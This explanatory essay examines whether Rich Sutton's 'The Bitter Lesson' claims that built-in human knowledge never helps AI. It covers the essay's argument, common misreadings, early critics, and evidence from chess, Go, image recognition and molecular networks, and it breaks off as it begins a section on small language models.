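# Does "The Bitter Lesson" say that human knowledge never helps AI?

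## What the essay says about human knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, compares two long-standing approaches to building artificial intelligence. Researchers can write what they know about a subject into a program, or they can give the program a way to work the subject out for itself using a great deal of computation. Sutton argues for the second approach, but he writes in the essay's summary that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term". People who cite him as having proved that it never helps, as some do, are therefore misreading him. Most of the essay is about what happens after the short term, and it is much more critical of building in human knowledge than this quotation suggests.

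Sutton teaches at the University of Alberta. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He is an expert, but he also has a stake in the argument, because it favours methods of the kind he helped to invent. He gave an earlier version of it in a 2016 talk at the Fields Institute, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, and acknowledged in the abstract that his perspective was "undoubtedly biased" by 38 years of research.

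### The terms

Domain knowledge is what people know about a particular subject, such as chess strategy or the physics of molecules. It becomes built-in knowledge when researchers put it into a system by hand instead of letting the system learn it. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that the knowledge the essay discusses belongs to the researchers who build the system.

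A general method applies across subjects and improves with more computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. Search means trying many possible moves or solutions and keeping the best. Learning means adjusting a system automatically from data or experience. According to Synced's 2017 report of the 2016 talk, Sutton considers a method scalable to the extent that its performance grows in proportion to the computation it receives. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they draw only on general principles. "Strong" methods were those with human knowledge built in.

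The idea of inductive bias limits how literally anyone can take the essay's advice. An inductive bias is an assumption in a learning system's design that makes the system prefer some solutions before it has seen any data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell described the idea in 1980, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes a list of useful biases from him that begins with factual knowledge of the domain. So built-in knowledge can be one kind of inductive bias, and a general preference for simple answers is another.

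Nobody could follow advice to build in nothing, because every learner needs some inductive bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range, and a learner has seen three cases: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, so the data don't favour any answer. Anyone who guesses 0 is relying on a preference for simple rules that did not come from the data.

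### The argument, step by step

Sutton starts from a loose version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. The familiar version is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Recent data support Sutton's version. Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It rose almost not at all until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The largest projects gain computation much faster because their developers also buy more chips and train for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

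Sutton says that researchers mostly work as if the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, building in knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. The assumption is roughly right within a single project, so built-in knowledge helps at first. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", massively more computation becomes available. The system with built-in knowledge reaches a plateau, where more computation or effort brings little further gain, while the general method keeps improving. At some amount of computation, the crossover, the general method overtakes it.

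Sutton briefly gives three reasons why researchers could not simply use both human knowledge and more computation. Time they spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other. They also become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. Finally, built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to benefit from general methods and more computation. Only this last reason, which turns out to matter a lot, is about the systems rather than the researchers who build them.

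Sutton then sums up the history in four observations: researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems; this helps at first and pleases them; in the long run "it plateaus and even inhibits further progress"; and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the approach that succeeds relies less on human knowledge.

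The essay draws its evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to exploit the game's special structure. The program also contained considerable chess expertise, as Michael Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but success came about twenty years after chess, through large-scale search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges, generalized cylinders or other features that researchers had designed by hand. Sutton reports which approach won in each field but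 gives no performance measurements, so readers cannot learn from the essay alone how much human knowledge helped at first or how much computation the winning methods needed to overtake it.

### What Sutton concedes and what he does not

"The Bitter Lesson" concedes that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", which is probably a stronger claim than defenders of the practice would make. It also grants that doing so is "personally satisfying to the researcher" and that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other".

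Sutton mentions the early gains and the satisfaction of building in human knowledge to explain why clever people keep doing something he thinks they should stop, not to praise the practice. He calls it a mistake that the field keeps repeating, and he says people have to understand its appeal in order to resist it. He does concede that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, and he still holds that view. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge". But in the essay he takes back most of the concession in the same sentence by adding that "in practice they tend to" conflict.

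In the long run, Sutton writes, the leveraging of computation is "the only thing that matters". He says the attempts to avoid search in Go proved "irrelevant, or worse". In speech, as in the games, researchers tried to make systems that worked the way they thought their own minds worked, and he calls the result "a colossal waste of researcher's time". These strong claims are compatible with human knowledge helping in the short term, since years of work can bring improvements every year and still produce nothing that lasts.

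Sutton's second argument does not depend directly on the falling price of computation. He writes that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex because the outside world is. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. He wants systems that can discover as people do, not systems that contain "what we have discovered". On this argument, hand-written knowledge will always be incomplete, because it is finite and the world is not. He adds that building our discoveries into a system makes it harder to see how discovery itself works. This objection is more about science than performance, and it would apply even if the built-in knowledge improved a system's scores.

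The essay's treatment of vision suggests that "only" should not be taken strictly. Sutton says the successful networks use just "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small detector at every position in an image, on the assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. That is a simple idea about space that people built in, so a strict reading would rule out one of his own examples of success. It seems more plausible that he wants researchers to build in as little as possible and to keep what they do build in general. Vision research has since moved in that direction, without eliminating built-in structure. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that convolutional networks have largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure.

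### When the conclusion follows

To see what the argument requires, suppose that a general method gains one point on a test each time computation doubles, and that computation doubles every two years. Built-in knowledge could affect this progress in several ways.

- Case A: the knowledge gives four points at once, but the system that contains it gains nothing from further computation.
- Case B: the knowledge adds four points to a method that also goes on gaining one point per doubling.
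- Case C: the knowledge gives nothing at the start but raises the gain to one and a half points per doubling.

| Years (invented example) | Computation | General method alone | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4× | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 16× | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 64× | 6 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 256× | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

In case A, the general method catches up with the system with built-in knowledge after eight years and then overtakes it. In case B, the system with built-in knowledge stays four points ahead permanently. In case C, its lead grows from two points after eight years to four after sixteen.

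Sutton's conclusion requires case A or a milder version of it, in which the system with built-in knowledge still gains half a point per doubling and the general method catches it after sixteen years instead of eight. The conclusion fails in cases B and C. In case B, the knowledge adds four points once and nothing after that, yet the general method never overtakes the system. For that to happen, the whole system has to stop improving, or at least improve more slowly than it would have without the knowledge.

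Cheaper computation also improves the systems in cases B and C, so it cannot show which case applies, but it does affect how soon the crossover comes in case A. Four doublings take about seven years at Epoch AI's rate for chip prices, but less than two at its rate for the training of frontier language models, where computation doubles every 5.2 months. A university group and a leading AI company could therefore hold the same view of built-in knowledge and sensibly make opposite decisions about it. Nielsen complains that "ultimately", the essay's word for when general methods win, could mean five years or a hundred, and that difference is serious for anyone choosing a method today.

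Theory slightly supports Sutton's argument in the very long run. Ebtekar and colleagues study an idealised general learner with unlimited computation and prove a limit on how much a rival can outpredict it. The limit depends on how much information about the data the rival already contains, so built-in knowledge gives the rival an advantage of fixed size. But no real computer can run this learner, and the researchers acknowledge that the advantage can be large when the rival is a specialised method with good background information.

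For actual systems, then, the argument depends on the claim that built-in knowledge complicates a method. The lost time and the psychological commitment explain why some researchers were slow to change course, but not why a second team could not add the old knowledge to the winning general method and land in case B. That plan fails only if the knowledge hampers the method. Sutton gives this claim one sentence, hedged with "tends to", and does not describe a mechanism.

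For example, a speech recogniser might first convert all sound into phonemes from a fixed list that its designers chose. Any information the list leaves out is lost before learning begins, and no amount of computation can recover it, as in case A. Other complications do much less harm. If hand-written chess rules halve the number of positions that a program can examine, the program loses the benefit of one doubling of computation. In the invented example, that is a single loss of one point, so a system that started four points ahead is still three ahead, which is case B with a smaller lead. An assumption that the system can later revise from data may do even less harm. The important question is whether the knowledge limits what search and learning can later find. Sutton expects that it usually will, because of what happened in chess, Go, speech and vision. He told Patel in 2025 that the lesson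 is an empirical observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next seventy years.

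## How to tell a fair summary from the misreading

People often summarize "The Bitter Lesson" in a single sentence, which leaves out most of the argument. Some omissions change what Sutton claimed, and a reader can catch most of those by asking four questions.

- Does the sentence give a time horizon? Sutton claims that general methods win "ultimately" and "in the long run". Without words like these, the claim would also cover a project due next month, where he expects built-in knowledge to help.
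- Is it about domain knowledge that researchers build in? People invented search and learning too, and Sutton recommends both. He does not set computation against human design in general.
- Does it describe a historical pattern and not a law? Sutton draws on seventy years of research and writes that using human knowledge and using computation "tend to" conflict in practice. He does not claim that they must.
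- Does it leave room for knowledge that helped before a general method overtook it? A system can lead its field for ten years and still lose in the end.

### Some real summaries

The usual encyclopedia definition does well on all four. It describes the lesson as the observation that, in the long run, general approaches that scale with available computing power tend to outperform approaches based on understanding a specific domain, because they make better use of the falling cost of computation. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give almost the same definition but leave out "in the long run". Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, a post by an economist preparing to teach the essay, also leaves it out. A student who reads only these versions could expect a general method to perform better on a project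 due this spring.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He paraphrases Sutton's argument as saying that more computation and less built-in knowledge "has always won out" over the history of AI. "Won out" suggests a final result, so the paraphrase partly keeps Sutton's point about the long run, but "always" is stronger than "tend to". In Brooks's defence, the only hedge in Sutton's opening sentence is "ultimately".

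In *Human-Pilled*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) borrows from that opening sentence but drops the hedge "ultimately". O'Reilly writes that Sutton concluded that general methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human expertise "by a large margin". O'Reilly soon adds that brute force wins "in the end", but anyone who quotes only the earlier sentence will leave out the time horizon. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, the software developer Casper Rooker (2026) starts with a fair sentence that includes "ultimately", but then drops the hedge and writes that search and learning have proved much more effective than "any alternative" that uses human knowledge.

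Two other summaries are worse. CodeSOTA's *Bitter Lesson* (2025), an online guide, says general methods beat "human-engineered approaches. Every time." This presents the pattern as a law, and "human-engineered" would also cover the neural networks that won. TypeSafe AI's *The Bitterest Lesson* (2026), a company blog post, reduces the essay to "compute beats algorithms". The post's next few sentences are much closer to Sutton's essay, but people are likely to repeat the short version.

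| Summary (the sentence alone) | Time horizon | About built-in knowledge | Pattern, not law | Room for early help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brooks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| O'Reilly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CodeSOTA | No | No | No | Yes |
| TypeSafe AI | No | No | No | Yes |

All six leave room for early help, because "beat", "outperform" and "won out" are comparisons, and a method can lose a comparison and still be useful. None of these writers claims that built-in knowledge never helped. It is hard to find anyone who states the "never helps" reading as their own view. It appears mainly in the words of people correcting it, such as the machine-learning researcher Finbarr Timbers. Most people who hold it probably inferred it from a summary with no time horizon. When readers are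 told that computation beats human knowledge, but not when, the knowledge sounds like a waste of effort from the start.

Sutton's shortest version of the lesson does little to prevent the misreading that human knowledge never helps AI. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that he had recently tried to state the lesson in 26 words. As he recalled it, the advice was not to be distracted by human knowledge and to focus instead on methods that scale with computation. He didn't mention a time horizon or the early gains that human knowledge can bring.

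Quotation marks don't guarantee accuracy either. A summary on the website Feedbagel lists "building in our knowledge is a net negative in the long run" among its key quotes from Sutton, but he did not write that sentence. He wrote that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run. The invented quote has some basis, since he also writes that built-in knowledge eventually "inhibits further progress", but copying quotes directly from the essay avoids this kind of error.

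### Other claims that people attribute to Sutton

The best-known reading is "scale is all you need". Anna Rogers, who wrote the ICLR Blogposts post on human knowledge in language models, calls this the "hard" reading of the essay. In her "soft" reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. She doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously hold the hard version. In his doctoral dissertation on efficient machine learning, *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, Walton (2025) treats "scale is all you need" as a popular belief that grew out of a misinterpretation of the essay. He avoids the "never helps" mistake by noting that Sutton acknowledges the benefits of human knowledge.

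"Scale is all you need" and "built-in knowledge never helps" are separate mistakes. Someone could think hand-written chess rules are worthless and still think AI badly needs new learning algorithms. Another person could expect scale to solve everything eventually but build in knowledge today because it is more practical than waiting.

Sutton does not hold the scale view. He writes in the essay that human-knowledge approaches lost once computation had become cheap and researchers had found a way to use it well, so computation alone was not enough. He has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to develop learning algorithms that he thinks today's systems lack. People who have trained large models also offer evidence against the view. TypeSafe AI describes work at OpenAI in which models more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3 beat it at following instructions, because researchers had trained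 them for that task. Walton argues that scale cannot explain all recent progress, since many newer small models outperform older large ones.

The summary "compute beats algorithms" is also a misreading, because it suggests that algorithms don't matter. Sutton cannot have meant this, since search and learning are algorithms. He told Sequoia Capital that the essay is "not saying you don't need fancy algorithms", and that researchers do need them, as long as they scale with computation. He opposes progress that depends on more human input.

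People can also take the essay to mean that specialised systems are pointless. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation and explicitly agree with the bitter lesson. In their view, as scaling continues, researchers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. A system that covers many unrelated tasks has to divide its capacity among them, and training on one task can harm performance on another.

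The same distinction applies to game-playing programs. Patel relayed his friend Toby Ord's observation about MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games. MuZero was a general framework for training players, but each player could play only one game. Sutton replied that the idea was "totally general" and that its developers had not been aiming for one player across all the games. A method can therefore be general in his sense even when every system built with it can do only one task.

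### The early critics

The computer scientist Shimon Whiteson objected that the real question is which human knowledge to use, when and how, since convolutions are human knowledge too. This refutes the claim that human knowledge never helps. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's own position, since he names convolution as one of the few ideas that successful vision networks use. But it does expose a gap in his advice, which doesn't explain how a researcher could have known in advance that convolution would last longer than hand-designed edge detectors. In the 2026 interview, he answered that researchers should prefer whatever scales with computation. That is sensible, but often people can find out what scales only by trying it.

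Several of Brooks's six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong are versions of the same complaint, that the human work has moved rather than disappeared. People design the network's architecture and training procedure, assemble huge training sets, and put what they want the system to learn into the labels. Brooks's example is colour constancy, the human ability to see an object as the same colour in different light. A driving system mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says no human would make that error, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a stage that handles colour constancy, or they could collect and label enough images for the system to learn it. Brooks considers the second option "just as much building knowledge in" as the first, and calls it "sleight of hand" to pretend otherwise.

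This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI now succeeds without human effort. Whether it also refutes Sutton depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton criticises researchers who write their own understanding of a subject into a system. Choosing a training procedure doesn't do that, and a label such as "stop sign" gives the system the right answer but not a method for recognising stop signs. The complaint about architecture is stronger, because an architecture can contain assumptions about the subject. Brooks thought that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. Vision researchers have nevertheless moved towards networks with weaker assumptions of this kind, which is some evidence for Sutton.

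A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful compromise in which we encode knowledge that rules out only incorrect solutions, but added that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

Brooks's other objections are about the price of computation and the power it uses. He warned that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip moving from one year to twenty. Sutton's main argument would fail if computation stopped getting cheaper, but so far computation per dollar has kept rising, though unevenly. Brooks also complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of the time, and that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation when a human brain needs 20. These are reasons why a university group or a maker of small robots might sensibly ignore Sutton's advice, but they don't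 show that he is wrong about which methods end up performing best. Sutton now seems to share the concern about power, since Oak Lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. His co-founder Khurram Javed admits this is impossible with current technology.

Nielsen's complaint that "ultimately" gives no date is the most useful of the early criticisms, and it applies to what Sutton actually wrote. Sutton's only hint about timing is that the computation arrives in slightly longer than a typical research project. The general method can take much longer to win. By Sutton's own account, statistical methods took over language processing "gradually over decades".

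To show the problem, Nielsen imagines entering AlphaZero in the chess contests of 1997. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that its approach would have lost badly at that time to Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov. If so, a team that followed the bitter lesson in 1997 would have lost the match even though it was right about the future. Nielsen concludes that hybrids of knowledge and computation, such as Deep Blue, often do better than either alone, and that people should treat the lesson as a rule of thumb and check it case by case.

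He quotes another limit on the lesson from Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks it applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In physics, by contrast, researchers can often write down a symmetry exactly. This objection does count against Sutton, who lists symmetries among the things people should not build in.

Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to make a pocket calculator, and that better algorithms have sped up the factoring of whole numbers far more than Moore's law has. He expects the reply that these are not AI problems, and thinks that reply defines the difficulty away. But Sutton presents his lesson as one about AI research, so these examples count mainly against people who extend it to all of computing.

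### Sutton's later account of what he meant

In September 2025, Patel suggested to Sutton that the essay's lesson was not necessarily that hand-tuning by researchers doesn't work, but that it scales much worse than computation, which is growing exponentially. Sutton answered, "Yep." One word of agreement with someone else's paraphrase is weak evidence, but it fits the essay's text and is hard to reconcile with the "never helps" reading.

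Sutton had been much harsher earlier in the same conversation. Patel asked why researchers could not start with a system full of human knowledge and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said they always could, and that this doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". This fits with "always helps in the short term" only if "bad" describes how the projects ended. His wording is also stronger than the essay's "tend to". Brooks's "always", which looked like an exaggeration in 2019, is close to how Sutton now talks.

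Even so, Sutton was describing what has happened, not stating a law. Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once millions of AI researchers could do the hand-tuning, so that hand-tuning grew as fast as computation. Sutton replied "who cares about that?" and called the lesson an observation about one period. But he has not given it up. In July 2026, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that hard-coding human knowledge holds AI back in the long run, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).

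Sutton's explanation of why this keeps happening has narrowed since the essay. He told Patel that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, but said he was speculating. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that existing knowledge and learning "should be friends" but have been enemies in practice, because people who were fond of existing knowledge wanted it to win. Both explanations are about researchers' psychology, and he doesn't repeat in either the technical claim his argument depends on, that built-in knowledge makes a method worse at using computation.

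## When built-in knowledge was overtaken and when it kept its lead

Other researchers have made the measurements that Sutton's essay lacks, with mixed results. Chess and Go look like case A of the invented example, in which the general method overtakes a system that has stopped improving. In image recognition, built-in knowledge lost its lead but didn't become a handicap. Studies of molecules disagree, partly because each covers a limited range of computation, and a method that leads within that range could still be overtaken beyond it.

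### Chess

In its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. As Nielsen points out, it also evaluated those positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, a rook is stronger on an open file, a column of the board that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue's designers gave the rook about half the credit for an open file if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn and so might soon leave the file. The team later wrote that this feature was critically important in the second game of the match.

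The designers wanted this knowledge in the machine from the start. In their slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, they listed the aim of putting every evaluation term from chess books onto the chip, along with terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They described chip speed as "secondary" in the same list. Because Deep Blue combined search with built-in knowledge, the match result doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to search.

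Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the computer championships, is a better test. Until August 2020, it scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned over many test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the replacement, a small neural network that learned to score positions from millions of examples. Against version 11, Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. Its developers credited the network and the tuning that went with it.

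Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written formula for several more releases, hoping it would supply useful inputs to the network or the search. According to *Remove classical evaluation*, that never happened. They thought the formula was probably the best of its kind, but it had become unimportant to the program's strength and took up about a quarter of the code. They deleted it in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024.

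This is case A, and the crossover came 23 years after Deep Blue's victory. The formula stopped improving partly because the developers had frozen it, so its plateau was partly artificial. The failed attempt to reuse the formula is better evidence for Sutton, because the developers hoped the old knowledge would add to the new method, as in case B, and it didn't.

Chess knowledge has since come back as inputs that people design for the network, which learns from data how much each one matters. In January 2026, Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 dropped some of these as redundant and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 rating points over their predecessors, although other changes contributed too. A 44-point advantage means scoring about 56% against the older version.

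### Go

DeepMind made the best-known comparison in its 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It also trained a network of the same design to imitate moves from human games. The human-trained network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, although the human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

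That comparison doesn't show whether human games followed by self-play would have worked better. AlphaGo Master, a stronger version, had started from human games and also used hand-made features. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, but the result makes it hard to argue that starting from human games gave a lasting lead.

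Go therefore belongs under case A. Its crossover took a day, while chess took decades, but that was with a great deal of specialised hardware that nobody had in 1997. The human games were training examples rather than hand-written rules, so this is a test of human knowledge in a broader sense than Sutton's.

AlphaGo Zero contained some built-in knowledge. The rules of Go stay the same under rotation and reflection of the board, and DeepMind used this fact to make extra training positions. DeepMind dropped the technique in AlphaZero because chess lacks that symmetry.

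### Image recognition

Convolution was the knowledge that Sutton allowed in vision, and researchers soon tested whether networks could do without it. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has to learn even which squares are next to each other. After training on 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. On samples from a larger collection, the convolutional networks did better at 9 million pictures, but the transformers did better at 90 million and above.

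This looked like case A, with the crossover depending on the amount of training data. But three years later, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. The networks matched the published results of Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of computation.

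None of the three invented cases quite fits convolution. Its early advantage shrank to almost nothing, but within that range it didn't hold the networks back. The 2020 crossover was real for the networks that Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared, but it didn't show that convolution had reached its limit.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) helps to explain why the head start faded. It measures how consistently image models respond when someone shifts or otherwise transforms a picture. A design change intended to improve consistency helped, but larger datasets, larger models and modern training methods helped much more. However, the models were less consistent on new pictures than on their training pictures, and the gap grew for pictures unlike anything they had seen. Knowledge that a model has learned may therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions where a built-in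 rule would still hold.

### Models of molecules

Chemists often need to know the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give good answers but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. People already know an exact rule for this problem, which is that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Researchers can design a network that cannot break this rule, called an equivariant network, or let an unconstrained network learn the rule, usually from randomly rotated copies of the training examples.

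Physicists were among the first to object to Sutton's advice against building in symmetries. Nielsen quotes the high-energy physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the symmetries. Cranmer tentatively suggested that learning without the symmetries might take exponentially more data.

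The most direct challenge to Sutton comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular examples, showing each example once, and measured how quickly the error fell as computation grew. In every case it followed a power law,

L = F × C^(−γ),

where L is the error, C is the computation and F is a constant. A larger exponent γ means that the network gains more from each increase in computation. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

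| Network | Built-in rotational symmetry | γ | Error remaining after 10× computation | After 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.142 | 72% | 52% |
| EGNN | Simple, using vectors | 0.173 | 67% | 45% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% | 31% |
| eSEN | Detailed, higher-order | 0.403 | 40% | 16% |

This is case C. The network with the most detailed symmetry gained the most from extra computation, so its lead over the unconstrained network kept growing. The ordering was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted hours of training instead of operations, even though equivariant networks tend to use chips less efficiently. Penalising the unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent. Training it on rotated copies did not help either, in a separate test with 1% of the data and 100 passes.

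The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so the table alone can't prove that symmetry causes the difference. A test within eSEN gives cleaner evidence, because its exponent improved when the researchers let it represent symmetry in more detail. The bigger limitation is scale, since each run used a single chip. The largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters, and the largest eSEN had only 3.7 million. By the paper's formula, the biggest unconstrained run took about 4 × 10^17 operations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe the work as "academic-scale" and say that larger models are a natural next step.

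Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, had already gone somewhat further, from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, with networks that predicted how solid objects move when they collide. An equivariant transformer beat a standard one by a similar factor at every budget, which is case B. With enough passes over transformed copies of the training data, the standard transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant one, but it still used computation less efficiently.

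Brehmer and colleagues measured that lead by counting theoretical operations. Two of their models with the same count could still differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time, and the equivariant software was one of the main sources of inefficiency, so a team that pays for chips by the hour might not see the same advantage.

At larger scale, a network without built-in rotational symmetry can do about as well as one that has it, or better. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained such a network with 730 million parameters. On a standard test of finding stable materials it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, the design that had scaled best for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. Its error in predicting how crystals vibrate was lower, at 0.119 against 0.170. A smaller version, with 190 million parameters,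 predicted energies more accurately than eSEN on all seven groups of molecules tested, and forces more accurately on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but the researchers estimate that the total computation was about the same.

These results don't strictly contradict the scaling study. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic unconstrained network, while Bigi and colleagues used a transformer that processes the links between neighbouring atoms. The poor exponent of 0.142 may therefore be partly due to the basic network rather than the missing symmetry. But Bigi and colleagues compared finished models and did not fit scaling curves, so their results don't show where a crossover would occur. The best reading for now is that the lead in case C was real in the range Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, and that a better general method can erase it at larger scale.

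Other developers have moved in the same direction. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend away from strict equivariance when data is plentiful, and gives AlphaFold 3 as the most notable example. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules without the symmetry that its developers had built into AlphaFold 2. Developers are switching because training on transformed copies of the data gives similar performance with simpler software and less computation. That is a good reason to switch, but similar performance falls well short of Sutton's claim that general methods are the most effective "by a large margin".

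Giving up the built-in rule can also mean losing exact rotational symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports a strict test of this symmetry on which networks with the rule built in score above 0.98, mostly a perfect 1, while several leading unconstrained networks score close to zero. The test penalises even tiny violations, so the low-scoring networks' predictions can still be very accurate.

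Those violations sometimes matter, as Bigi and colleagues found with titanium. In one highly symmetric crystal form, the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, even though the form is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network used to find a stable arrangement therefore leaves the atoms where they are, while the small errors of an unconstrained network push them towards a more stable form. This helps researchers looking for stable materials but hinders those studying the original crystal, who can avoid the problem by restoring the symmetry when they use the network.

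#### Which knowledge is worth building in

Bigi and colleagues suggest a rough way to judge in advance whether a symmetry is worth building into a network, by estimating how many transformed copies of an example the network would need in order to learn the symmetry.

- Mirror reflection needs two versions of each structure, counting the original.
- Rotation needs about 20,000.
- Shifting the atoms around a box ten ångströms wide (a billionth of a metre) needs about a million, and the network still wouldn't know what to do outside the box.
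- Reordering a list of 30 neighbouring atoms, which makes no physical difference, needs 30 factorial, or about 3 × 10^32.

Current practice follows these numbers fairly closely. Almost all modern networks for this task have the rules about shifting and reordering built in, several leave out rotation, and many don't strictly enforce reflection. So even the "unconstrained" networks that do well against equivariant ones have a lot of physics built in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a plain transformer with neither rotational symmetry nor any built-in preference for nearby atoms, and it soon stopped learning.

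Built-in knowledge also has to be true. Many networks for molecules assume that the energy is a sum of contributions from pairs, triplets and larger groups of atoms, and that the later terms soon become negligible. Bigi, Domina and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning*, report that researchers believed this until recently. Newer evidence suggests that the sum often converges slowly or not at all when one model has to cover many kinds of material. A network that cuts the sum short has the same problem as the speech recogniser with a fixed list of phonemes. The paper's new design keeps rotational symmetry but drops the doubtful assumption. The researchers caution that a more expressive network won't automatically predict better.

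### Small language models

People could easily cite the title of a November 2026 study, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, against Sutton. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven datasets of ordinary English, children's stories, Shakespeare, computer code and mathematics questions. They wanted to know whether one standard design suits all seven equally well.

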